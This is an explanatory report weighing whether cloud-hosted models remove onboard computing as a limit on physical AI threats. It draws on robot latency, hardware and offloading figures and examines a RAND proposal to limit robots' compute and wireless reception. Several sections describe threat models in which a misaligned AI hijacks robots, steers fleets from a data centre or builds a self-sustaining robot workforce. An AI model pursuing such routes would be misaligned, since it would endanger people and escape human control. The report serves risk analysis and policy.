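# Does Cloud Computing Remove Onboard Compute as a Limit on Physical AI Threats?

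## What a robot computes, where it can be computed, and what a bottleneck is

Cloud robotics means running part of a robot's software on outside computers that the robot reaches over a network. It matters for AI safety because the most capable AI models need far more computing hardware than a battery-powered machine can carry. If such a model can steer a robot from a data centre, the small computer inside the robot may no longer limit what an AI system could do in the physical world. The same would be true of a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. How much the onboard computer still limits an AI depends on which parts of the robot's computing can run elsewhere.

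1X (2026), which makes the household humanoid NEO, described a way of controlling the robot with a video model of 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts; their count is a rough measure of a model's size). The model runs on a server with several GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. Given a written instruction and a picture of the scene, it generates a video of NEO carrying out the instruction over the next five seconds. A second network works out which movements would produce that video, and the robot performs them. Computing the video takes 11 seconds and computing the movements takes one more, so the server needs about 12 seconds to produce five seconds of motion.

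The network adds almost nothing to that twelve-second wait. *Your robot can’t be smart, fast, and free. Evolution solved that already*, an opinion article in The Next Web, estimates that a round trip over a wide-area network takes 30 to 100 milliseconds, which is less than one per cent of the wait. Once NEO starts to move, though, some of its computing cannot wait for a round trip. Its joints have to stay on course and its body upright from one hundredth of a second to the next. If a cup slips, the video the server made beforehand still shows it in the hand. 1X reported that pouring and drawing remained hard, and that tasks calling for quick reactions will need faster inference (running a trained model).

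### Three layers of control

Engineers who build humanoids tend to divide the work by speed. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, describe the common pattern: a slow model interprets the scene and the instruction, a faster one produces commands, and a controller turns the commands into coordinated motion. In the announcement of Figure's *Helix*, a model for humanoids, the company's engineers gave the reason for pairing a slow network with a fast one. Models that understand images and language are general but slow, and the policies that move robots well are fast but narrow. (A policy is whatever maps a robot's observations to its actions, usually a neural network.)

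Motor control and balance form the lowest layer. In the later version described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, this layer is a network of only 10 million parameters that reads the state of the joints and the motion of the body and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes another example, the Unitree G1 humanoid, in which a learned policy sets new target positions for the joints 50 times a second and servos push the joints towards those targets 500 times a second. This layer needs little computing and little data, since joint readings are far smaller than images. But it needs a reply within about 1 to 10 milliseconds, because a standing humanoid is always starting to fall and its lean grows at a calculable rate until it is corrected. This fast onboard cycle of sensing and correcting is called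 the local control loop.

The layer above it is action generation, which turns camera images and a goal into movements such as reaching for a handle and closing the hand. Figure's version reads the head and palm cameras, the fingertip sensors and the joints, and updates its targets for the whole body 200 times a second, which is fast for this layer. The larger models surveyed in *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026) produce new actions from a fresh image only a few times a second, and most of the leading ones have between 5 and 14 billion parameters. They also need images, which take a lot of bandwidth to send. For *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) ran robot software on onboard, edge and cloud hardware. Streaming three low-resolution cameras without loss of quality used about 100 megabits a second. They expected to need a reply within 100 to 200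 milliseconds from the action model they tested, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence.

Planning is the top layer. For example, a planner decides that the milk carton has gone bad, that the bin is across the room, and that the robot should walk there next. Huh and colleagues used GPT Astra as the planner, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that had not been trained for the kitchen where it was used. Their Unitree G1 robot first explored and mapped the room. When asked for medicine that was out of view, Astra used stored images to find the right drawer. It then called ready-made skills (navigate, open drawer, pick) one at a time, reading each result before choosing the next. A planner like this can have as many parameters as any frontier language model, now trillions, and can take 1 to 10 seconds to make a decision. Chiam and colleagues explain that this delay does little harm because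 the layer below keeps acting on the last plan until the next one arrives.

The boundaries between layers are conventions that vary by company. According to The Next Web, the first Helix had a planning model of roughly 7 billion parameters that ran seven to nine times a second, which is much faster than a planner has to run.

### Models that choose the movements

Two kinds of neural network compete for the middle layer. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and puts out robot actions. A world action model also predicts what the cameras will see. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, define it as a policy that couples the choice of actions with the prediction of future observations while the robot is running. In simplified notation, where "~ p( · | … )" means "drawn from a probability distribution that depends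 on …":

VLA: actions ~ p( · | current image, instruction)

World action model: (future images, actions) ~ p( · | current image, instruction)

NEO's video model and second network follow the design Zhang and colleagues call "imagine-then-execute", which generates video first and then derives actions from it. DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, generates both together. The DreamZero paper, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), explains that real camera images are then fed back into the model's memory, which keeps errors in the imagined video from accumulating.

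World action models need a lot of compute to predict the future as video. They refine the video in repeated steps, so one action can take several full passes through the network. Chiam and colleagues report that DreamZero needed two of Nvidia's GB200 data-centre GPUs to run about seven times a second.

Both kinds of model usually output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions from a single run of the model. Pohland and colleagues set π0.5 to produce 50 actions at a time and had the robot carry out 20 of them before switching to a newer chunk. If a robot performs 30 actions a second, those 20 take two thirds of a second, which is how long the next run of the model has to finish. If it finishes so late that the queue of actions empties, the arm halts and jerks. Pohland and colleagues saw this happen on a slow onboard GPU with no network.

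Chunks make a slow or distant model usable. A longer chunk covers a longer delay, but the robot spends more time acting on an old observation. The age of the observation behind the current action is called observation staleness, and it grows until a newer chunk takes over.

### Onboard, edge and cloud

A robot's models can run onboard (on the robot), at the edge (on a nearby server, for instance in the same building) or in the cloud (in a distant data centre). Remote cognition means running a robot's perception, planning or action model anywhere but on the robot.

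Companies differ in where they run their robots' models. Chiam and colleagues report that Figure runs Helix entirely on the robot, while Physical Intelligence runs its π0.7 model on a single data-centre GPU off the robot. 1X does both. Its NEO robot carries a Jetson Thor, Nvidia's computer for robots, for perception, reasoning and control, but the action model in *Introducing Redwood AI* (2025) works with a language model that runs off the robot and infers from conversation what the user wants. In *Physical AI*, the Shanghai team recommends keeping the loop that keeps the machine safe on the robot, so that it never waits for a network, and letting heavier computing move off the robot while the connection is healthy.

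Four properties of the connection decide how much can move. Latency is the time from capturing an observation to receiving the action computed from it. The Shanghai team writes the whole delay, up to the moment the motors respond, as a sum:

total delay = sensing + encoding + uplink + computing + downlink + decoding + start of motion

Time spent waiting in a queue also counts toward the total delay. A model that runs in 5 milliseconds can still answer too late to be useful if its input has waited in a queue for 100 milliseconds. The physical task sets the limit on total delay, which is a few milliseconds for balance and minutes for choosing the next step of a laboratory experiment.

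Jitter is variation in latency from one message to the next. A controller can allow for a steady delay but not for an unpredictable one, so a link with a steady latency of 100 milliseconds can work better for a robot than one that varies between 30 and 200. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link carries per second. Upload bandwidth matters most for robots, because they send images and receive only short lists of numbers. An outage is a period in which no messages get through, and a fallback is what the robot does by itself during one. It may stop, hold its position or finish the chunk it already has. The safe choice depends on the machine; for example, a wheeled base can brake, but an arm holding a heavy load cannot simply cut power to its motors.

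### Early cloud robotics

The idea of moving a robot's computing to the cloud is older than the models that now make it attractive. James Kuffner proposed "cloud-enabled humanoid robots" at a robotics workshop in 2010, arguing for shared computing over a network. RoboEarth, which the European Union funded from December 2009 to November 2013, built a repository where robots could share object models, maps and task descriptions. Its cloud platform, Rapyuta, followed in 2013 and let robots run their software on remote computers. The same year, researchers used Google's object-recognition service to help a PR2 robot grasp objects.

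Most of this early work offloaded mapping, recognition and grasp planning, which could tolerate delay. From about 2017, other researchers moved servers closer to the robots to shorten the delay, an approach called "fog robotics". Now the remote computer may run a general model that determines what the robot should do and, in NEO's case, how it should move.

### What "binding constraint" means

The binding constraint on an activity is the limit that, if relaxed while the others stayed fixed, would most increase what can be done. Suppose a robot clears dishes, and each part of the system limits how many items it can clear an hour. If its model runs onboard, the robot's rate is the lower of the limits set by the model and the body. If the model runs in the cloud, the network link sets a third limit, and the rate is the lowest of the three.

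| Task (items an hour) | Onboard model | Cloud model | Link | Body | Result onboard | Result with cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing unfamiliar dishes | 10 | 200 | 40 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Carrying crates on a fixed route | 100 | 200 | 40 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Clearing dishes where the signal is poor | 10 | 200 | 6 | 25 | 10 | 6 |

Cloud computing can remove a limit completely and still change the outcome only a little. In the first row, onboard compute is the limit. The cloud model is twenty times more capable, but output rises only two and a half times, to 25 items, because the robot's hands then become the limit. Faster hands would raise output to at most 40, where the link would become the limit. In the second row, cloud computing changes nothing because the body is already the limit. In the third, offloading makes things worse unless the robot keeps its onboard model and uses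 whichever model works better.

The "most increase" in the definition is measured over equal steps, such as ten per cent more of each thing or the same sum of money spent on each, and different kinds of step can identify different limits as the bottleneck. When two limits tie, relaxing either one alone achieves nothing. Real limits also trade off against each other, which a simple minimum does not capture. Pohland and colleagues found that added network delay lowered their robot's success rate and that a faster remote GPU restored it. A robot can also tolerate more delay by moving slowly.

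### Which threats are in question

In this report, a physical AI threat is harm that a misaligned AI causes, or lasting power that it gains, through machines it directs, such as humanoids, vehicles, drones or factory arms. The term does not include harm that an AI does through software alone or by persuading people, or harm that people do with robots for their own purposes.

Physical AI threats vary widely in scale. In the smallest, an AI takes over one robot and injures someone or wrecks equipment. In a larger one, a single model controls thousands of robots of the same make and uses them all for the same purpose. In the largest, a robot workforce can run and repair the power stations, chip factories and data centres that the AI needs, so the AI could carry on without people. An attack with one robot needs only that robot and perhaps a few minutes of connection, while a self-sustaining workforce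 needs a vast number of robots working for years over links that nobody manages to cut. There is no reason to expect the same constraint to limit both.

There are four competing answers to the question of what limits physical AI threats. The first is that onboard compute is the limit, as analysts at RAND, an American policy research institute, have claimed, because a robot that must react quickly and work anywhere has to carry its own intelligence. The second is that cloud computing has removed that limit, because the heavy computation can happen in a data centre and the little that must stay on the robot already fits on it. The third is that the communication link is the limit, because its delays and outages restrict what a distant model can do and its owners can switch it off. The fourth is that robot bodies are the limit, because there are too few of them and they are too clumsy, fragile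 and dependent on human upkeep for extra intelligence to make much difference.

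## The case that onboard compute is the limit

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) considers what could happen if large numbers of robots came under the control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any intellectual task that a person can. The RAND paper, written for policymakers, compares a hijacked robot to an insider threat, because people have already let it into the home, the street or the factory. The attacker could be anyone from a lone criminal to a hostile state, or a misaligned AGI acting for itself. The scenarios range in severity from a robot that stalks or threatens one person to robots across a country that might attack infrastructure together before the authorities can regain control.

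That worst case requires robots that can move around, handle objects with dexterity, and run an AGI model on an onboard computer. The authors warn that millions of such machines might be "one software update or hack away" from an insurgency.

Their proposal for limiting the computer applies a cybersecurity principle called least functionality. A system gets only the functions its job requires, so that anyone who hijacks it can do less with it. A robot would have no unnecessary sensors, no arms if it doesn't handle objects, no more speed or torque than its task requires, and only as much processing power as its functions need. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. By the same reasoning, a robot whose hardware cannot run a large AGI model is "likely less useful to an AGI-enabled adversary".

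### The unstated premise

Laid out step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. The harm a hijacked robot can do grows with the range of things it can do.
2. A mobile robot with dexterous hands can do a great many things, provided that something intelligent enough directs it.
3. An AGI would be intelligent enough, but running one takes far more computing hardware than an ordinary robot controller does.
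4. The hardware that runs the AGI has to be on the robot.
5. Therefore a robot without that hardware is less useful to an adversary who has an AGI.

Vermeer and colleagues state or imply everything in this argument except the fourth step. The conclusion does not follow without that step, because the adversary could run the AGI on a server and send instructions to the robot.

Other parts of their paper suggest that they see this remote route. They describe the world's robots as the arms and legs of a body, and the AI tools that instruct them as its brains. They also propose banning mobile robots from receiving wireless signals except from authorised sources, which would shut out a distant AGI as well as a malicious update. The proposals to limit onboard computers and wireless reception therefore depend on each other. A small computer keeps the AGI from running on the robot, but the AGI could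 still steer the robot from elsewhere unless its radio is also restricted.

The fourth step also has a weaker version that is easier to defend. If the connection fails or someone cuts it, a robot with an AGI onboard keeps its full intelligence, while a robot that an AGI steers from a distance has only what its own computer can run. So even if cloud computing works well, onboard compute still limits what an AI can do through robots that have lost their connection. This weaker claim may be enough to justify the words "less useful".

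### What a robot can carry

Good physical evidence supports the third step, that an AGI would need more hardware than a robot carries, at least if AGI models turn out to be as large as today's frontier models. Nvidia's leading computer for robots, Jetson Thor, has 128 gigabytes of memory, can read 273 gigabytes from it each second, and draws between 40 and 130 watts (Maheshwari, 2025, *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*).

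Memory limits a model's size. Developers often compress a model by storing each parameter in four bits, or half a byte. With that compression, Thor could hold at most 256 billion parameters, with no room left for the robot's other software. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes.

Memory speed limits how fast a large model can answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every parameter the model uses. If a model used all of its 200 billion parameters, Thor would have to read 100 gigabytes per token, which takes more than a third of a second. A plan of 100 tokens would take about 37 seconds, while robot planners usually take 1 to 10 seconds. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster, but the whole model still has to fit in memory.

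Nvidia's own measurements show the same decline with model size. Handling up to eight requests at once, Thor produced a total of 151 tokens a second from a language model with 8 billion parameters, but only 12.6 from one with 70 billion.

Data-centre chips are much faster than onboard ones, but a humanoid could not power one for long. Chiam and colleagues estimate that Thor has about a tenth of the computing power of a B200, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A Blackwell GPU draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. A humanoid's battery stores about 2 kilowatt-hours, and its normal motion draws a few hundred watts.

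They write that such a chip would flatten the battery "in minutes", which is only loosely true. A 2 kilowatt-hour battery could run the chip alone, at 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, for 86 to 100 minutes. The table below includes an assumed 300 watts for the rest of the robot.

| Computer on the robot | Computer's draw | Whole robot's draw | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor | 40–130 W | 340–430 W | 4.7–5.9 hours |
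| One Blackwell GPU | 1,200–1,400 W | 1,500–1,700 W | 71–80 minutes |
| Two Blackwell GPUs | 2,400–2,800 W | 2,700–3,100 W | 39–44 minutes |

These times are generous because they leave out the power needed for cooling and for carrying the extra weight. The robot would need a battery six or seven times larger to run two of the GPUs for as long as it can run Thor at full power. Tileubay (2026) explains in *The edge AI wall* that more computing needs more battery and more cooling, and both add weight that shortens the running time further. Tileubay is an independent researcher with a rival method to promote, but this part of the argument is ordinary engineering. *Humanoid robots expose the limits of chasing higher TOPS* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that designers of chips for humanoids are now paying less attention to peak speed and more to efficiency within tight limits on power, cost and delay.

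The battery matters much less for some other machines. An electric car with a 60-kilowatt-hour battery could run a 1.4-kilowatt GPU for 43 hours while parked, and a factory arm runs on mains power. Cost protects those machines instead. Chiam and colleagues point out that a manufacturer has to pay for each robot's computer before selling the robot, so it buys the cheapest computer that will do the job. An adversary who hijacks a machine gets only the hardware the manufacturer installed.

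An unoptimised version of DreamZero, the world action model that needs two GB200 chips, took 5.7 seconds on a single GPU to compute 1.6 seconds of robot actions, according to *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*. The robot would have spent most of its time waiting. Nvidia's researchers cut the delay to 150 milliseconds by using newer chips, splitting the work between two GPUs, compressing the model and retraining it to need fewer steps.

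Chiam and colleagues put the computing power of those two chips at roughly twenty times that of a Thor. If speed scales with computing power, a Thor would need about three seconds for each chunk, so the robot would move for 1.6 seconds and then stand still for more than a second. This is an estimate, not a test result. A smaller model would run faster but be less capable. When Nvidia's researchers trained a version with 5 billion parameters on the same data, its average progress through a set of easy pick-and-place tasks was 21 per cent, against 50 per cent for the full-sized model.

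### What already runs onboard

One objection to the RAND argument, independent of the cloud, is that many useful models are small and more of them fit on a robot each year.

Figure's first Helix model ran on two low-power GPUs inside the robot, one for a 7-billion-parameter planner and the other for an 80-million-parameter network that moved the arms and hands. Figure reports that robots with this system picked up thousands of household objects that were not in the training data. Its successor, Helix 02, also controls the legs. In Figure's demonstration, a robot unloaded a dishwasher, put the dishes away and reloaded the machine, completing 61 actions in four minutes without human help. The announcement gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often the robot can do this.

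Other companies have made similar choices. In June 2025, Google DeepMind announced a version of its Gemini Robotics model that runs on the robot without a network. Chiam and colleagues expect smaller robot makers such as Sunday and Dyna to initially favour models that fit on a Jetson or a consumer GPU, since their early robots work in narrow, controlled settings.

A single narrow task needs very little hardware. Singh, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget*, used the entry-level Jetson, which has a sixteenth of Thor's memory. Two small arms had to grasp a beanbag together, carry it to a marked zone and let go. The policy has 52 million parameters and learned the task from 100 demonstrations. It succeeded in 18 or 19 of 20 trials at each of three levels of numerical precision.

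The computer could keep up partly because the task did not require it to run the model quickly. Each run produced 100 actions, and the arms performed ten a second, so they could move for ten seconds after a single observation of the beanbag. To observe it again before every action, the model would have to finish each run within 100 milliseconds. At full precision a run took 114 milliseconds, which Singh and colleagues reduced to 18 by storing the model's numbers in 16 bits. *CT-VAM* (2026) describes another manipulation policy that runs entirely on a small Jetson, and notes that faster onboard computing can make the robot's movements more stable.

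World action models, the most demanding kind, have begun to fit too. *Long-WAM* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that computes an action chunk on Thor in 379 milliseconds, down from 1,215 before optimisation. It saves time by stopping its video prediction while the frames are still mostly noise and working out the actions from that rough forecast. It also processes new camera images while the robot is still moving, and does much of its arithmetic with four-bit numbers. In separate trials on a Unitree G1, it stacked a moving cup into another cup 19 times out of 20. π0.5, the Physical Intelligence model that Pohland and colleagues used in their measurements, failed every time.

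This result weakens DreamZero as evidence that onboard compute is the limit. Nvidia's researchers needed two data-centre chips to run DreamZero, a world action model, in real time. Eight months later, a group that included Nvidia researchers ran a different world action model on a robot's computer several times faster than DreamZero's figures would suggest. Because the models differ, this does not mean that DreamZero itself would now fit on a robot's computer.

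Onboard compute still limits how well these models work. Huang and colleagues found that their model did better on long tasks when it could remember more of what it had seen, but making the memory eight times longer more than tripled the computing time on a desktop GPU. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) still treats the delay on Thor and its predecessor as a possible bottleneck for responsive control. Compression may also save less energy than expected. In the experiments of *LoopQ* (2026), storing a policy's numbers in fewer bits never reduced the energy that Thor used to complete a set of simulated tasks. That measurement included the energy used by the simulator, which a real robot does not have to run, so the effect could differ on a working robot.

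### Skills fit on the robot, but frontier planners do not

Most of these onboard successes involve motor skills, such as grasping, placing and walking. The RAND argument is instead about an intelligence that can use a robot's skills in ways its makers never planned. Another experiment in *Long-WAM* separates motor skills from this kind of intelligence.

Huang and colleagues tested their motor model on 50 simulated household tasks, some requiring a single skill and others a sequence of skills. They then added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a planner, without changing the motor model. Astra broke each task into short instructions, set how long the robot followed each one, and sometimes corrected the position of the hand. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

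| System | Single skills | Sequences seen in training | New sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor model alone | 67.9 | 15.8 | 6.1 |
| Motor model alone, choosing new actions more often | 84.4 | 11.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 31.5 | 22.4 | 20.8 |
| Motor model with GPT-6 Astra | 85.6 | 38.8 | 35.0 |

The planner added almost nothing on single skills, where the motor model did nearly as well alone once it chose new actions every 15 steps. On new sequences, choosing actions more often did not help, but the planner raised the success rate from about 6 per cent to 35 per cent. A good motor model also mattered. Astra paired with π0.5 succeeded on only 19 per cent of new sequences, slightly fewer than Astra managed without π0.5.

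This experiment is better evidence than DreamZero that onboard compute is the limit. The motor model runs on Thor, but the ability to combine familiar skills into an unfamiliar task came mostly from Astra, which runs in OpenAI's data centres. A robot limited to its own hardware would lose much of that ability, which is the one an adversary would most want. However, the experiment took place in simulation, and it included no smaller planner, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a planner that fits on Thor would have kept. Figure's dishwasher demonstration suggests that a small onboard planner can handle at least some long sequences if it is trained for them.

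### How long the gap lasts

How much protection this gives depends on how quickly small hardware can run models as capable as those at the frontier. The research group Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single top gaming GPU matched the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters from May 2025 scored 61 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model that ran in Anthropic's data centres, had scored 60 per cent seven months before.

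The comparison ends in August 2025 and may overstate how capable the small models are. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag could be longer in practical use. The tests also involve answering questions rather than directing a robot. Thor, a computer built for robots, has more memory than the gaming GPU used in the comparison but is slower. It took three and a half times as long as a top gaming GPU to run Huang and colleagues' model.

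More recently, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best models anyone can download, whatever their size, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. An adversary can put a downloadable model on a robot without stealing anything. But the lag for robots is at least that long, since the best downloadable models can be far too large for Thor.

Even if the lag is steady, the robot is always behind the frontier. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index of overall ability since September 2024, so a lag of 6 to 12 months amounts to 7 to 14 points. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. A lag of that size could matter if the robot has to outwit defenders who use frontier models.

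Many harms do not need the best model available, though. If a certain level of ability makes a hijacked robot dangerous, limited onboard compute only postpones the danger until a model small enough to run on the robot reaches that level. Based on Epoch AI's figures, that might happen about a year after a data-centre model gets there, or later if small models are worse at planning than their test scores imply.

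Robot chips are improving as well. Chiam and colleagues note that memory has doubled with each of the last two generations of Jetson, from 32 to 64 to 128 gigabytes. Nvidia advertises that Thor has up to 7.5 times the computing power of the previous generation, but on the models that Maheshwari lists, it was only 1.3 to 4.9 times faster.

Improvements in models create a difficulty for the principle of least functionality. A manufacturer that follows the principle installs the smallest computer that can do the robot's job with current models. The robot may stay in use for ten years, while the models that fit on its chip become more capable and an update can install them. A computer that was too small for a dangerous model when the robot left the factory may be large enough later. To keep the protection, a regulator would have to base hardware limits on what future models could do with the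 hardware. That is hard to predict, and such limits would rule out many useful robots now.

The lag may hinder a misaligned AI more than it hinders a human adversary. A person who hijacks robots can load them with any model that follows orders. A misaligned AI that is too large to run on the robots would have to leave a smaller model in control and rely on it to pursue the same goals after the connection is lost. This may be difficult for the same reasons that people find it difficult to align AI. While the connection lasts, the AI can avoid this problem by directing the robots from the data centre.

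## The case that cloud computing removes the limit

A data centre can direct a robot if the parts of the robot's control that need a large model can wait for a network. Chiam and colleagues argue that they can, because the planner needs the most compute and can tolerate the delay, and even the jitter, of a wireless round trip. The fast control loop can tolerate neither, but they argue that it needs little enough compute to run on the robot.

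Mars rovers show that remote planning can work despite long delays. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) mentions, in a list of recent advances, that Anthropic's Claude has planned a route for a Mars rover. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a computer on Earth could not steer a rover around rocks in real time. A route is still useful when it arrives because the terrain has not changed.

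Chiam and colleagues add that the amount of planning grows with the variety of the robot's work. A robot that repeats one job needs little planning and can carry its whole model, while one that must handle whatever comes up needs a large planner. This matters to the RAND argument because an adversary would most want a hijacked robot to put familiar skills to unfamiliar uses, and that ability is also the easiest to supply from a distance.

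The division is less clear in the middle layer, because action models need a lot of compute and also fairly fast responses. In a modest version of the cloud argument, they stay on the robot and only the planner moves to the cloud. In a more ambitious version, they move too, and the robot keeps little more than balance, motor control and a radio. Chiam and colleagues estimate that such a robot could use a 20 to 30 watt computer, whereas a Jetson Thor draws up to 130 watts.

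### Moving the action model off the robot

Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, tested the ambitious version on paper. They work at Nvidia, which sells both robot computers and data-centre chips. Their tool, VLA-Perf, calculates how soon a robot would receive an action after its cameras capture a scene:

total latency = sum of all computing times + sum of all network transfer times

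time for one transfer = network delay + amount of data ÷ bandwidth

For the computing times they use a roofline model, a standard way to work out the fastest that a chip could run. Each operation in a neural network requires the chip to read data from memory and do arithmetic on it. The chip can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the time:

time for one operation = the larger of (arithmetic ÷ arithmetic speed) and (data read ÷ memory speed)

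Real software is slower than this ideal. On an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, VLA-Perf predicted that the action model π0 would take 14.7 milliseconds with one camera and 30.4 with three. A version that other engineers had tuned for that GPU took 20.0 and 36.8 milliseconds, or 73 to 83 per cent of the predicted speed. That is close enough for comparing options whose speeds differ by several times. The comparison used only one kind of GPU and did not include a network.

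π0 is a 2.7-billion-parameter predecessor of π0.5. The table gives the predicted latency on Thor and on a B100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, over various connections. The last column is the number of times a second the model could run if each run had to wait for the one before.

| Where π0 runs | Connection | Latency | Runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor, on the robot | None | 52.6 ms | 19.0 |
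| B100, nearby | Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 119.7 |
| B100, in the cloud | Wired, fast cloud | 23.4 ms | 42.8 |
| B100, nearby | 5G | 27.8 ms | 35.9 |
| B100, nearby | 4G | 73.0 ms | 13.7 |
| B100, in the cloud | 4G, slow cloud | 273.4 ms | 3.7 |

The B100 takes 3.2 milliseconds to run the model, so it is faster than Thor whenever the network adds less than about 49 milliseconds. On 5G, the round trip to the server takes 20 milliseconds, and uploading the images takes most of the remaining time. But the 5G row assumes a server close to the robot. If the data had to travel on to the fast cloud, the total would be about 48 milliseconds, only slightly faster than Thor.

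The 5G result also depends on compression. Judging from the figures, the robot uploads about 46 kilobytes per observation, a tenth the size of three uncompressed images at the resolution π0 uses. Uncompressed images would take 45 milliseconds to upload over the same link and raise the total to about 68 milliseconds, slower than Thor. Pohland and colleagues, who measured real hardware, concluded that the bandwidth requirement makes "naive cloud offloading impractical".

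Ordinary cloud connections may be slower than the faster ones in the table. The Next Web cites a measured round trip of about 30 milliseconds over a fast wired link, but puts typical deployments at 100 to 300 milliseconds. At those typical delays, a robot would get its actions sooner by running π0 onboard.

Larger models change the comparison. Jiang and colleagues designed bigger versions of π0 and calculated how often each could run without any network. The last column below, derived from their figures, shows how much delay a network could add before the B100 was no longer faster.

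| Model size | Thor | B100 | Network delay at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters | 19.0 runs a second | 314.4 | 49 ms |
| 9.1 billion | 3.9 | 73.6 | 243 ms |
| 16.7 billion | 2.1 | 39.7 | 451 ms |
| 81.3 billion | Does not fit | 9.6 | No tie |

With the 16.7-billion-parameter model, even a slow cloud over 4G would be faster than Thor, which would need almost half a second for each run. So the heavier the model, the worse the connection can be before offloading is no longer faster. This is the strongest quantitative support for the cloud argument, because the argument that onboard compute is a limit is about heavy models.

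The largest model does not fit on Thor because VLA-Perf stores each parameter in 16 bits, which takes 163 gigabytes. At four bits per parameter, it would take about 41 gigabytes and fit easily. But Thor's slow memory would limit it to about three runs a second, a third of the B100's rate, because of the time needed to read the parameters. The larger models are all hypothetical, so no one knows how much better they would control a robot.

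VLA-Perf leaves out camera and motor delays, and it calculates speed without measuring whether the robot completes its task. The second omission matters most for asynchronous inference, in which the robot keeps moving while it waits for its next actions. According to Jiang and colleagues, it would raise the rate over 4G and a slow cloud from 3.7 runs a second to 50.5. But each action would still be based on an observation more than a quarter of a second old, which they warn may make the actions worse.

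### Where to cut a model in two

A robot that already has a GPU could share the work with a server. Jiang and colleagues considered running π0's large vision and language part on a server's B100 and its small action expert, which produces movements, on the robot's Thor. This split was slower than using the server alone in every case, and usually slower than using Thor alone.

The problem is the amount of data the two parts exchange. The action expert needs the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that the language model keeps for every word and image patch in its input. Sending the cache to the robot takes 12.4 milliseconds over very fast Ethernet, 43.7 over Wi-Fi 7 and 257.7 over 5G. These times imply a cache of about 15 megabytes for each observation. The finished answer, a chunk of 50 actions with 14 numbers each, takes up only about 1.4 kilobytes.

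This finding applies only to splitting π0 where the most data passes between its parts, so it does not rule out keeping a small model on the robot and a large one in the cloud. Other designs pass much less data between models. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. In Hi Robot, the large model writes short instructions in ordinary language for a smaller action model. In Helix, the slow network summarises the scene and the goal in a compact set of numbers, which it passes to the network that moves the body. Figure runs both networks on the robot, but almost any network connection could carry a message that small.

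Because the channel is narrow, developers must train the smaller model to act on a brief message and give it its own view of the scene to fill in what the message omits. An instruction such as "pick up the cup" does not include the cup's position after someone bumps the table.

### One server for many robots

A shared GPU can also do work that would otherwise need a chip in every robot. Chiam and colleagues tested this with DreamZero, the video-predicting model that needed two GB200 chips to run in real time. They ran a faster version on one B300, a newer data-centre GPU, and measured how many robots the GPU could serve in turn.

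Each run of the model gives a robot a 1.6-second chunk of motion, so the next chunk has to arrive within that time, including any wait behind other robots. The GPU could handle at most seven robots. With seven, 99 per cent of the chunks arrived within 1.16 seconds and none came too late. A server with eight such GPUs could therefore run 56 robots.

These numbers are based on a round trip of 10 milliseconds, which in practice requires a server in or near the robots' building. A distant data centre could still meet the limit. If the round trip took a steady 300 milliseconds, the slowest one per cent of chunks would start at about 1.45 seconds. That would leave only 0.15 seconds to spare, so a brief burst of jitter could stall several robots. The robots would also react later to anything that had changed since their last images.

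Chiam and colleagues achieved this speed partly by cutting the model's refinement of each video to a single step. They had not retrained DreamZero to work that way, as Nvidia's researchers had, so the quality of the resulting movements is unknown. On the other hand, a GPU is harder to share among robots when it runs a video model than when it runs a VLA such as π0. One robot's request to a video model already keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, so the GPU has to serve the robots one after another. A VLA leaves much of that capacity idle, and Chiam and colleagues expect that a GPU could handle many robots' requests together.

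Sharing a data-centre GPU among robots also saves scarce materials. By one estimate, a shared GPU needs a smaller amount of advanced silicon per robot than onboard chips do once it serves more than about seven robots, and less memory per robot once it serves more than about five. If these estimates hold, robot makers will have a financial reason to build robots controlled by a remote model, even if there are safety arguments for running the model onboard.

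### Robots that already use remote models

Google researchers ran robot models on outside computers before the current wave of humanoids. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the approach to SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model broke a request such as cleaning up a spill into steps for other software to carry out. RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA), followed in 2023. Google trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Its largest and most capable version had 55 billion parameters and ran on four AI chips outside the robot. It produced one to three commands a second, too few for many manipulation tasks.

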